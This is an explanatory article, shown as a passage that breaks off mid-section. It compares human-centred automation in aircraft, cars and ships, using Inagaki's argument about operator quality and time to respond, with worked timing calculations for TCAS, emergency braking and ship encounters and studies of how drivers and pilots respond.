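# How Human-Centred Automation Differs Between Aircraft, Cars and Ships: Operator Quality and Time to Respond

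## What is human-centred automation, and why might it differ between domains?

Human-centred automation is an approach to designing automated systems in which people and machines work together, and a person usually keeps command and is responsible for the result. Aviation researchers developed it for airliner cockpits around 1990, and designers of cars, ships and power plants have since adopted it.

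Two systems for preventing collisions show why it is awkward to apply aviation's idea of human-centred automation to cars. When two airliners converge, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) aboard each aircraft works out an escape manoeuvre and instructs the pilot to climb or descend. The system does not move the controls, so the pilot can fly the manoeuvre or decline to. A car with automatic emergency braking also begins with a warning when it closes too fast on the vehicle ahead, but if the driver is late to respond, the car brakes without the driver's command or approval. If "human-centred" means that the human commands, the airliner's system qualifies and the car's does not, even though automatic braking is meant for drivers who have not responded to the warning.

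Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, addressed this mismatch in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (2006). He argued that the right form of human-centred automation varies with the mode of transport because operators differ in quality and in the time they have to respond.

### The aviation principles

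By the 1980s autopilots and flight computers did much of the flying on a normal trip, and some accidents had begun to result from how crews and computers interacted. In 1985 a Boeing 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot countered the resulting yaw by lowering the left wing, but gave the crew no clear sign of how large a correction it was making. When the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled over and dived to 9,500 feet before he regained control. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) uses the case to show how a crew can lose track of a problem while the automation compensates for it. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented the US airlines, complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine.

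Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, defined human-centred automation in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. His subject was the wide range of systems in which machines do a great deal but people still have a critical role. The definition excludes fully autonomous systems, in which people have no such role once the designers have finished.

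The principles start from the premise that the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety. The human must therefore be in command. To command well, a person must take an active part in the operation, which requires good information about it. The human must be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably so that people can notice when it goes wrong. The automation must also be able to monitor the human, and each must know what the other intends. Billings added that designers should automate a function only for a good reason and should make the automation simple to learn and operate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, adopted all of these principles. Its *Human Factors Training Manual* (2005) calls for the operator to have "essentially unlimited authority".

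Most of these principles apply readily across domains. Nobody argues that a car should be unpredictable or that a ship's officer should be uninformed. The disputed principle is that the human must be in command, which two separate arguments support.

One argument for giving people authority over automation is fairness. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), Sidney Dekker recalls Billings's reasoning that the system will hold the air traffic controller responsible in the end, and you cannot hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. The other argument is that automation can fail. Digital devices break down in unpredictable ways, so somebody has to detect the fault, correct for it and carry on. Billings thought people suited to that job because they can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on analogy in new situations.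 Weather, and structural failures like those that struck several airliners in 1989, kept producing situations that no designer had foreseen.

Both arguments depend on the human having time to use the authority. Billings knew that there might not be enough time, and wrote that designers must use automation if a task is so time-critical that people may be unable to perform it effectively. He also wanted machines to monitor people because people, too, fail unpredictably. The founding document therefore already contained the basis for Inagaki's challenge, though Billings did not build on it.

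Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied the supervision of machines, found ten meanings of "human-centred automation" in use and argued, as Inagaki reports, that some contradict one another. For example, a designer who takes the term to mean that the human has final authority will leave emergency braking to the driver, while one who takes it to mean that driver and car should together perform as well as possible will let the car brake. Billings's definition, which stresses cooperation, fits the second meaning better than his first principle does.

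### Sheridan's scale and the added level 6.5

People need a way to describe how much a machine does before they can argue about how much it should be allowed to do. Sheridan provided a ten-point scale in 1992, and Inagaki added a step. The table paraphrases the scale and illustrates each level with an invented example of a ship on course to hit another.

| Level | What the computer does | On the ship |
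|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer watches, judges and steers |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen shows every course that would clear the other ship |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three courses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one course |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The ship turns once the officer presses "accept" |
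| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The ship turns in 20 seconds unless the officer presses "cancel" |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out | A voice announces a turn to starboard and the ship turns |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The ship turns, then a message reports the turn |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The officer has to ask what the ship has done |
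| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The ship turns, whatever the officer does |

TCAS sits at level 4. It offers one manoeuvre and the pilot does the rest.

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, where the default changes. If an officer does nothing, the ship keeps its course at level 5, but at level 6 the officer has in effect consented to the turn. Inagaki therefore holds that the human remains the final authority only up to level 5. From level 6 upwards, he writes, the human "may not be in command". The "may" is sensible, because how much command survives at level 6 depends on the time available, which the scale does not measure. An officer who is awake and at the screen gives up very little with 20 seconds to veto the turn, but if there is only half a second, the veto is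 worthless.

Inagaki and his colleagues Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh introduced level 6.5 in the late 1990s to deal with emergencies. Level 6 is too slow for some emergencies because the machine gives the operator time to veto its action while the danger grows. At level 7 the machine acts without waiting, but the operator learns of the action only afterwards. Researchers call the result an automation surprise, in which the vehicle does something and the operator cannot tell what or why. At level 6.5 the machine announces the action and then carries it out immediately, so the operator cannot veto it in advance but knows what is happening.

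Real systems do not always fit a single level of the scale. Inagaki places automatic emergency braking at level 6.5 and an automatic system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground at level 6, yet both warn the human, wait for a response, and take over if none comes. The scale has its critics, and the boundary between these two levels is blurred. The argument about command depends on the distinction between acting with approval and acting without it, which is much clearer.

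### Authority, responsibility and the passing of control

Authority is the power to decide on a control action and carry it out, and responsibility is being answerable for the result. In Billings's cockpit the captain has both, and the first principle depends on keeping them together. Automatic emergency braking separates them. The car has authority for a second or two, but responsibility must rest with a person or a company because a car cannot be held accountable. ICAO warned of "complicated and unavoidable liability issues" if automated systems made the decisions instead of human operators.

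People and machines can divide authority in two ways. They share control when both act on the same task at once, as when a driver steers and a lane-keeping system adds a gentle force to the wheel. They trade control when only one performs the task at a time and the job passes back and forth. The person can start the trade, as when a pilot engages the autopilot after take-off, or the machine can, as when a car brakes for an inattentive driver.

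Simultaneous control has its own danger, because the pilot and the automation can work against each other. Inagaki illustrates this with the crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya in 1994. During the approach, the pilot unintentionally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then tried to land anyway without properly cancelling it. He used the elevator to push the nose down, but the automation treated his input as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Trading control completely, to either the pilot or the automation, would have avoided the conflict between them.

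Older methods of dividing work between human and machine did not deal with trading, because they all produced a fixed division. A designer would give each function to whichever did it better, automate everything possible and leave the rest to the human, or choose the cheapest arrangement. Inagaki objects that an operator who is better than the machine at nine in the morning may be worse after a long shift, or with only five seconds to decide. The designer therefore has to set who does what and when. Adaptive automation means systems that move functions between human and machine as conditions change.

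Such a system needs a rule for when to make the change. Under a critical-event strategy, a specified event triggers it, such as terrain ahead with no response from the pilot. A measurement-based strategy uses continuous estimates of the operator's workload or of overall performance. A critical-event strategy is simpler to build if designers can define the event and sensors can detect it. A measurement-based strategy is harder because it has to track the operator's state as it changes, and operators differ from one another.

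### Inagaki's argument

Inagaki (2006) asks whether the human must be in command at all times and in every mode of transport. Inagaki also asks whether automation that monitors the human and detects inappropriate behaviour or performance may act to resolve the problem, or may only warn. This second question arises from Billings's principles, which require the machine to monitor the operator but do not specify how it may respond to what it finds.

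His two factors explain why design solutions from aircraft may not suit cars. Airline pilots train thoroughly and continually, so a designer can assume a good deal about what they know, whereas private drivers may have an incomplete or wrong understanding of their car's functions. After a collision warning, a pilot typically has about 15 to 35 seconds before the danger arrives, while a driver has a few seconds at most. Advice is useful to someone who can understand it, check it and act on it in time. As skill and time decrease, advice becomes less useful and the case for automatic action grows stronger.

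He concludes from this that support for the operator should come in layers. The first layer improves the human's understanding of the situation, with displays that show why the automation has reached its judgement, what it is about to do and what it cannot do. This layer leaves the human in command and fits easily with the aviation principles. The second layer is trading of authority, for cases where the first has not worked.

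Better information is not always enough, because a system that relies entirely on the driver's response cannot help a driver who does nothing after a warning. Inagaki cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1993 and 2001, in which 37.9% of drivers neither braked nor steered. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who reacted in time to avoid one. It also cannot be used to estimate how many of the passive drivers would have braked after a warning, since few cars of that period had a warning system. Inagaki therefore compared warnings with automatic braking in computer simulations of drivers, and warnings alone led to more collisions.

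Professionals fail in the same way. Inagaki's examples include the watch on a container ship that struck a fishing boat off Hokkaido in 2005 after a collision alarm had sounded, and fighter pilots who do not respond to a ground warning. These cases complicate his scheme a little. Fighter pilots are among the most highly trained operators, yet he accepts a system that takes the controls from them. In that example, lack of time justifies automatic action however good the pilot is, and operator quality matters only in that a pilot who has blacked out temporarily cannot fly. Inagaki offers no formula for weighing operator quality against time to respond.

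He proposes situation-adaptive autonomy, the principle that the appropriate level of automation changes with the situation. By his analysis, the pilot should decide whether to abort a take-off while the aircraft is still slow, but the computer may need to decide as the aircraft nears the speed beyond which it can no longer stop on the runway. The operator and the vehicle are the same throughout. Strictly, then, domains differ because different situations are common in each. Ordinary drivers face many emergencies that leave only a few seconds to respond, while airline pilots face few.

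The best objection to this comes from Billings's principle that automation must be predictable. Billings observed that adaptability and predictability conflict, and a machine that changes its own level of authority is highly adaptable. An operator who does not know whether the machine will advise or act may hesitate, or act against it. Inagaki partly agrees, conceding that a badly chosen level can produce undesired results and that some measurement-based strategies can themselves cause automation surprises. This is a reason to prefer systems that take over on a few clearly defined events.

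Regulators had already begun to accommodate both sides. The 2003 human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that automated systems never remove the user from the command role. It also recommends that automation should not be able to veto a user without any means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision", and cites earlier work by Inagaki in support. However, it advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. An imminent collision carries great risk and often some uncertainty, so this advice would stop the automation from acting where the exception for lack of time would allow it. Inagaki's argument implies that shortage of time should take priority when the two conflict.

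### "Except in pre-defined situations"

Billings's guidelines state that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations". He expected designers to eventually enable systems for avoiding terrain, other traffic and wind shear to act independently, and he asked whether the industry should permit it. ICAO kept the exception, on the condition that the human can easily countermand the automation.

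This condition is hard to meet, because countermanding an action takes time and the machine was allowed to act when time was short. Inagaki suggests that consent given in advance could also preserve some of the human's command. His example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilot responded to a terrain warning at once by pulling up and applying full thrust, but the speed brakes were still extended from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. A pilot would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together. Inagaki argues that if the automation had retracted the brakes, it would have served the pilot's evident intention, and that the operator could have approved such life-saving actions beforehand. An airline can build that kind of approval into training and procedures, but it is doubtful that someone who buys a car with emergency braking has approved anything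 in the same sense.

Either route requires defining in advance the situations in which the machine may take over. Fifteen years after Billings wrote the exception, Inagaki observed that nobody had fully clarified what those situations were.

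## How much time do pilots, drivers and ships' officers have to respond?

A pilot who receives a warning 25 seconds before a collision has less than 25 seconds to respond, because the aircraft needs some of that time to climb or descend out of the way. Similarly, a car needs time to stop and a ship needs time to turn. Time-criticality describes how short the time is between the first sign of danger and the last moment at which a response still works.

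Three quantities determine whether a response will succeed. Let A be the time available, from the first sign of danger to the collision. Let V be the time the vehicle needs to change course or stop, and H the time the human needs to notice, understand, decide and act. Then:

time left for the operator = A − V

margin = A − V − H

An operator has time to prevent the collision if the margin is positive, but not if it is negative. A machine that acts by itself has its own value of H, which is usually much smaller. Automatic action therefore matters most when the margin is negative for a person but positive for a machine. If V alone is greater than A, neither a person nor a machine can prevent the collision, though either may make it less severe.

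### The steps in a human response

Moving a control takes up a small part of H. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives typical times for a pilot to spot and avoid another aircraft, based on US Naval Aviation Safety Center data.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| See the object | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Decide whether to turn left or right | 4.0 |
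| Move the controls | 0.4 |
| Wait for the aircraft to begin moving | 2.0 |
| Total | 12.5 |

The last 2 seconds belong to V. Of the pilot's own 10.5 seconds, 9 go on realising and deciding. Realising is slow partly because an aircraft on a collision course stays at the same point in the windscreen and hardly seems to grow until shortly before impact. Meanwhile the distance closes quickly. In 12.5 seconds, two light aircraft meeting head-on at 120 knots each cover 0.8 nautical miles between them, and two jets at 450 knots each cover 3.1. (A knot is one nautical mile, or 1.85 km, per hour.)

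Warning systems can lengthen A by detecting the danger earlier and shorten H by doing some of the steps for the operator. After two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, US accident investigators concluded that a traffic alerting system would have given 30 to 39 seconds' notice. An instruction saves more time than an alert because the pilot doesn't have to choose a manoeuvre. Air traffic controllers can give instructions too, but they have to detect the conflict, assess it, devise a solution and pass it on by radio. EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, noted that TCAS does the equivalent work in less than a second. Controllers' radar displays then updated only every 4 to 10 seconds, and the altitude they showed for a manoeuvring aircraft could be wrong by up to 500 feet.

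### Converging aircraft

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies give the closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to closest approach, so two jets 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds from closest approach.

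The division misleads when two aircraft drift together slowly, because they can be dangerously close while the calculated time is still long. TCAS therefore also issues alerts at set distances. The FAA gives two stages of alert:

- A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, or at a distance of 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles. It helps the crew to find the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it.
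- A resolution advisory, which is the instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, comes 15 to 35 seconds before, or at 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles.

Both times increase with altitude. Below about 1,000 feet TCAS gives no instructions at all.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses its instruction. TCAS projects the results of a standard climb and descent, assuming the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

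ICAO expects pilots to respond to the first instruction within the same 5 seconds and to later ones within 2.5 seconds, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association. They should accelerate up or down at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

These figures can be used to estimate how much time a pilot has. Suppose TCAS tells the pilot of a level aircraft to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, 25 seconds before closest approach, and that the aircraft must gain 400 feet of separation, the minimum in an example from Katz and colleagues. At 0.25 g the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent and another 14.5 seconds to gain the rest of the separation. V is therefore 17.6 seconds, which leaves the pilot 7.4 seconds to respond. A pilot who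 responds in the expected 5 seconds has a margin of 2.4 seconds, and each further second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet.

This estimate is strict, because a pilot who waits 10 seconds still gains about 340 feet, which is less than the target but probably enough to avoid a collision. If the other crew also follows its instruction, each aircraft has to move only 200 feet, and each pilot has about 15 seconds. Modelling cited by Katz and colleagues estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. The allowance of 5 seconds therefore seems adequate for pilots who follow the instruction, but not all pilots do.

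Pilots have more time than drivers, but about 7 seconds, or even 15, leaves little room to check whether a TCAS instruction is right. IATA tells crews to follow the instruction at once, even against a controller's orders, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This makes it harder to accept Inagaki's description of pilots as having enough time to grasp the situation, validate the warning and begin a manoeuvre.

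ACAS X, the family of systems that succeeds TCAS, models the pilot more realistically. Its designers used a geometric distribution instead of a fixed delay, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each second. If that chance is one in five, about 11% of pilots will still not have responded after 10 seconds (0.8 to the tenth power). The EU (2025) requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the latest version of TCAS or ACAS Xa, the ACAS X system meant to replace it.

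In a simplified case of the optimisation behind ACAS X, Katz and colleagues found a region close to the collision where the best policy is to give no instruction, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it. They also found a region further away where waiting is better than acting. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, it may not yet be clear which will end up above the other, and an early instruction could send the pilot the wrong way. Earlier warnings also mean more unnecessary ones, which distract pilots and reduce their trust. Designers therefore cannot give pilots more time simply by alerting them earlier.

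### Rising ground

The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) protects against flying a sound aircraft into terrain. Its computer combines the aircraft's position, height and speed with a worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and runways, and projects two zones ahead of the aircraft. The crew receives a caution if terrain enters one zone and a warning if it enters the other. According to Inagaki, the caution comes about 40 to 60 seconds before a potential impact and the warning about 20 to 30 seconds before.

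Earlier ground proximity systems had no such database and often warned too late. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) cites several studies indicating that an alert in the last 5 seconds does not leave the crew and aircraft enough time to respond effectively. EGPWS therefore improved on these systems by increasing A, with the pilot still flying the manoeuvre.

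Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports an analysis of how quickly pilots respond to these alerts. Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, which makes the system, used records from more than 18 million flights and counted a response when the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees after the alert. The most common response time was 2 seconds. Response times were very similar for "terrain, pull up" and milder alerts, although Ishihara had expected pilots to react faster to "terrain, pull up".

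The 2-second figure covers only pilots who responded within 10 seconds of an alert, when the recordings stopped, so it is not typical of all pilots. The records also do not show the weather or time of day, and in clear daylight a pilot who could see the ground may have had no need to pull up. The result does show that trained crews can begin a manoeuvre well within the 20 to 30 seconds a warning gives them.

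IATA advises crews flying at night or in cloud to respond to terrain cautions and warnings immediately, without stopping to diagnose them. Crews have a better chance to understand the situation before an alert, when they can display a map of the surrounding terrain. But in 65% of the terrain alerts Honeywell analysed, neither pilot had selected that map.

### A stopped car ahead

A car's forward collision warning system does a similar calculation to TCAS. A laser or millimetre-wave radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and its speed, and the system sounds a warning when a collision looks possible. By Inagaki's figures, the warning comes at most a few seconds before the collision would happen.

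Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) is 3 seconds, or 83 metres, from a stopped car. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it needs 55 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration).

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before the brakes act and another 55 metres while braking. Only 83 metres are available, so the car hits the one in front at about 49 km/h. With an automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car travels only 8 metres before braking and stops after 63 metres, with 20 metres to spare.

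V is the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 2 seconds. This is how long the car would take to cover its braking distance at its original speed, though it takes 4 seconds to stop. The operator therefore has 1 second to react and avoid the crash. The margin is minus 0.5 seconds for a driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and plus 0.7 seconds for the machine. Someone who had left the driving to the car would probably need longer than 1.5 seconds.

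The result depends heavily on the conditions:

- **Speed.** At 50 km/h V falls to 1 second, so with the same 3 seconds' notice the driver who needs 1.5 stops in time. At 130 km/h V is 2.6 seconds, and only 0.4 remain.
- **Road surface.** If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², V at 100 km/h is 3.5 seconds, and even an instant reaction cannot prevent the collision. The automatic system still cuts the impact speed to about 47 km/h, compared with 75 for the driver.
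- **The other car's movement.** If the car ahead is travelling at 80 km/h rather than standing still, the difference in speed is only 20 km/h and V is 0.4 seconds. The driver then has 2.6 seconds.

Close following causes the same difficulty for cars as slow convergence does for aircraft. Two cars driving 10 metres apart at 100 km/h have no closing speed, so the time to collision is infinite until the leader brakes. If both can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its reaction time. At 100 km/h, that gap is 42 metres for the driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and 8 metres for the automatic system.

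Steering can work later than braking. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², a car moves 2 metres to one side in about 0.9 seconds, so at 100 km/h a swerve may still succeed about a second after it is too late to brake. Swerving requires empty space beside the obstacle and a driver who can keep control. In the Japanese crashes that Inagaki cites, fewer than one driver in five tried to steer, while 42.6% only braked.

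### Two ships meeting

Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close at 30 knots. If they are 6 nautical miles apart, they have 12 minutes before a collision. A large ship needs some of that time to turn and more to get far enough from the other ship.

Suppose one officer wants to pass a mile clear while the other ship holds its course. If the ships have equal speed, they will come no closer than R × sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of the turn and R is their distance apart when the turn is complete. A 60-degree turn must therefore be complete by the time the ships are 2 miles apart, 4 minutes before they would have collided. If the ship takes 2 minutes to turn, V is 6 minutes and the officer has the other 6.

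A smaller turn leaves the officer less time to decide. After a 30-degree turn the ships separate more slowly, so the turn must be complete at 3.9 miles, nearly 8 minutes before the collision. Even if the ship turns in 1 minute, the officer has only a little over 3 minutes to decide.

With 6 minutes, an officer has more than 300 times as long as the driver in the previous example, which is enough to watch the other ship on radar, call the captain and try the radio. An operator controlling the ship from shore would have to do the same work in the same time. A machine that could decide in 0.3 seconds would have little advantage over an officer who takes 30. The more serious danger is that nobody notices or acts at all, as happened on the container ship off Hokkaido. Automation at sea is therefore useful mainly because it can keep watch continuously, whereas in a car it must react quickly.

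### Differences within each domain

The time available depends on the situation, so ships do not always allow minutes, aircraft tens of seconds or cars a second or two. The table applies the same arithmetic to six invented situations. In the two aircraft situations, both crews respond and each aircraft moves 200 feet.

| Situation | Time available | Vehicle needs | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
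| Airliners at high altitude, instruction 35 seconds ahead | 35 s | 9.6 s | 25.4 s |
| Airliners at low altitude, instruction 15 seconds ahead | 15 s | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Motorway at 130 km/h, stationary queue visible 400 metres ahead | 11.1 s | 2.6 s | 8.5 s |
| Car park at 10 km/h, pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead | 1.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.9 s |
| Open sea, ships closing at 30 knots from 6 nautical miles | 12 min | 6 min | 6 min |
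| Narrow channel, ships closing at 20 knots from half a nautical mile | 1.5 min | 2 min | None |

A driver who is looking well ahead on a motorway can have more time than a pilot at low altitude. The driver in the car park has less than a second despite the low speed, because the pedestrian is so close. (The difference between the two aircraft is somewhat exaggerated, since TCAS aims for more separation at high altitude.)

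Many ground proximity alerts also occur during low flying. Darby reports that 67% of those for an excessive rate of descent came below 200 feet. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute from that height reaches the ground in 8 seconds. A pilot whose engine fails late in the take-off run may have even less time to decide whether to stop. In cruise, height can give a crew time to recover from a mistake, as it did for the Boeing 747 near San Francisco.

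The ships in the channel have no good options once they see each other. Suppose each must move 150 metres sideways to pass safely. At 10 knots, on a heading 20 degrees off its original course, a ship takes about 85 seconds to do so, and may need another half minute to begin the turn. That is nearly 2 minutes, but the ships meet in 90 seconds, so a faster decision by an officer or a machine would not be enough. The officers need to know about each other before they come into view, by radio or through the automatic identification system (AIS), which lets ships detect one another by their broadcasts.

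Aviation routinely provides this kind of early information. Katz and colleagues describe three layers of protection against collisions. The first is flight planning and airspace design, which for example put eastbound and westbound aircraft at different altitudes. The second is the instructions of air traffic controllers, and the last is collision avoidance, which is active mostly in the final minute. Motorists have no controller to space them out, and often leave gaps of only a second or two. Pilots therefore have longer to respond partly because of how aviation organises its traffic.

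## How much can a designer rely on the operator's training?

Operator quality is how far a designer can rely on the operator's training, recent practice, knowledge of the system and fitness when needed. Inagaki divides operators into professionals, such as airline pilots, whose training a designer can rely on, and non-professionals, such as private drivers, who may misunderstand their own car.

The split between professional and amateur operators does not match the one between aircraft, cars and ships. Amateurs fly light aircraft, professionals drive lorries, and a container ship may share a channel with a family on a yacht.

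### Qualifying and staying qualified

Rules differ between countries, so the table gives one typical set for each kind of operator. It leaves out age limits and medical examinations.

| Operator | To qualify | To stay qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot (US) | Usually 1,500 hours of flying, written and flight tests, and a course on the aircraft type | Simulator training or checks every 6 to 12 months, and three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days |
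| Private pilot (US) | 40 hours of flying, written and flight tests | A review with an instructor every two years, and three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers |
| Lorry driver (EU) | A heavy-vehicle licence and a professional qualification, often through a course of 140 or 280 hours | 35 hours of training every five years, with no test required |
| Car driver (Great Britain) | A theory test and a practical test, with no minimum hours | No further training or test |
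| Ship's watchkeeping officer (international) | Usually at least 12 months at sea within an approved training programme, and an assessment of competence | Renewal every five years, normally by showing 12 months of service at sea |
| Skipper of a small private yacht (UK coastal waters) | No licence or test | No licence or test |

For emergencies, the last column of the table matters more than the middle one. A simulator can reproduce an engine failure or a TCAS instruction, and an examiner can stop an airline pilot who responds poorly from flying. No other operator in the table has to repeat such exercises every year. Ships' officers are professionals with long training, but they can renew their certificates by serving time at sea, most of which involves no near-collision. Lorry drivers can spend their 35 hours of periodic training in a classroom.

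Airline pilots also qualify on a particular type of aircraft and need another course to fly a different one. A car licence covers almost any car, so someone can pass the test in a car with no automation and then, with no further training, drive one that steers itself. In 2025 the EU added driver assistance systems to what learners must know, but member states have several years to apply the change, and it doesn't cover people who already hold a licence.

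The table slightly understates how much practice drivers get. A person who commutes by car gets far more practice at ordinary driving than a private pilot who flies 30 hours a year gets at ordinary flying. But the driver lacks practice at emergencies, and nobody checks whether they understand the car's automation.

### What drivers understand about their cars

Inagaki's evidence about drivers came from adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed set by the driver and slows the car to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. When the sensor stops detecting that vehicle, a system built for high speeds stays active. For a system built for low speeds, the designer can choose whether it stays active or goes on standby. Inagaki finds it hard to say which is better, and a driver who expects the wrong one will be mistaken about whether the system is still controlling the car's speed.

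In 2002 Inagaki and Kunioka tested this on a PC-based driving simulator. The simulator did not display the state of the cruise control, so participants had to rely on their mental models, their own ideas of how the system behaved. Even after training or experience with the system, participants lost track of its state and its actions surprised them. Inagaki attributes this to too much or too little trust in the system, and to mental models that were slow to change.

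The simulator had no display for the system, so this was a harder test than driving a real car, and the result could equally be an argument for better displays. However, the displays of the time showed that the system was following a vehicle, but usually not when it switched to a different one. If the system switched to a faster vehicle in the next lane, the car could speed up just as the vehicle directly ahead was slowing down.

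Drivers can learn how an automated following system behaves if they see it act often enough. Takae and Iwai (2005), in *A Study of Drivers' Trust in a Low-Speed Following System*, ran driving tests with an experimental car that could follow others at low speed. Drivers' trust fell when the car did something unexpected, but stopped falling as they came to understand the car better. In slow traffic, a driver may see the system speed up and slow down dozens of times in an hour. Drivers cannot learn about a failure this way if it occurs only once a year.

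By the late 2010s cars could steer themselves as well, and manufacturers relied on drivers to supervise. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers would step in when the automation did nothing. The participants were 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on developing automation. Each supervised a car that followed another around a test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the leading car swerved to reveal an obstacle about 3 seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

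In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so the drivers had to act. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to intervene. The other 60 had about half an hour of training, including videos, which told them that the system would not detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders from the car if they looked away for too long, and half of the 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

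Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. Victor and colleagues describe them as crashing with their eyes on it, although about six of the 16 who crashed after the longer training had glanced away in the last 5 seconds. The crash rate was 31% for drivers who had read the manual and 27% for those who had taken the training. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had only reminders to watch the road. The groups were too small for these differences to mean much.

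The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for those who did not. Several said they had expected the car to brake or steer. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have outweighed what the instructors had told them. By the previous section's arithmetic, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 70 km/h needs 1.4 of the 3 seconds, which leaves the driver 1.6 seconds. Waiting one second to see what the car will do uses most of that time.

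The study cannot show how many crashes the instructions prevented, because it did not test uninstructed drivers in a car that would not brake. The test track and the staff on board may also have encouraged drivers to do nothing, and some said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people would. But an owner whose car has driven faultlessly for a year has more reason to trust it than someone who has supervised it for 30 minutes.

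More recent work suggests that drivers learn from experiencing the system's limits. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) compares two studies in which people drove repeatedly with partial automation. Drivers who ran into these limits and had to take over trusted the system less than those who did not, and they monitored the road better, with fewer long glances away. Their trust also changed less when the system failed on the fifth drive.

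It is less clear that better monitoring leads to better action. In the 2018 study, the 16 drivers with the manual had their car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they met the rubbish bag. Six of them did not steer back from the drift, and five hit the bag. One earlier failure of a different kind therefore did not teach all of them that the car might need help.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compares manual driving with Level 2 driving in a simulator. At Level 2 on the engineering society SAE's 0 to 5 scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. Drivers took their first relevant action significantly later at Level 2, by which time the hazard was closer. Most acted proactively when driving manually. Operator quality therefore depends partly on the job the designer gives the operator, since a competent driver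 can be a poor supervisor.

### Do airline pilots follow TCAS instructions?

TCAS instructions are a good test of Inagaki's premise about professionals because crews train for them and each instruction specifies what the pilot should do. The aircraft's transponder also sends the instruction to ground radar stations, so analysts can compare it with what the aircraft then did.

*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) describes a EUROCONTROL study of a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,373 instructions. Among first instructions that lasted long enough to assess, Drozdowski and Michalski classed 38% as followed within 8 seconds and 34% as flown in the opposite direction.

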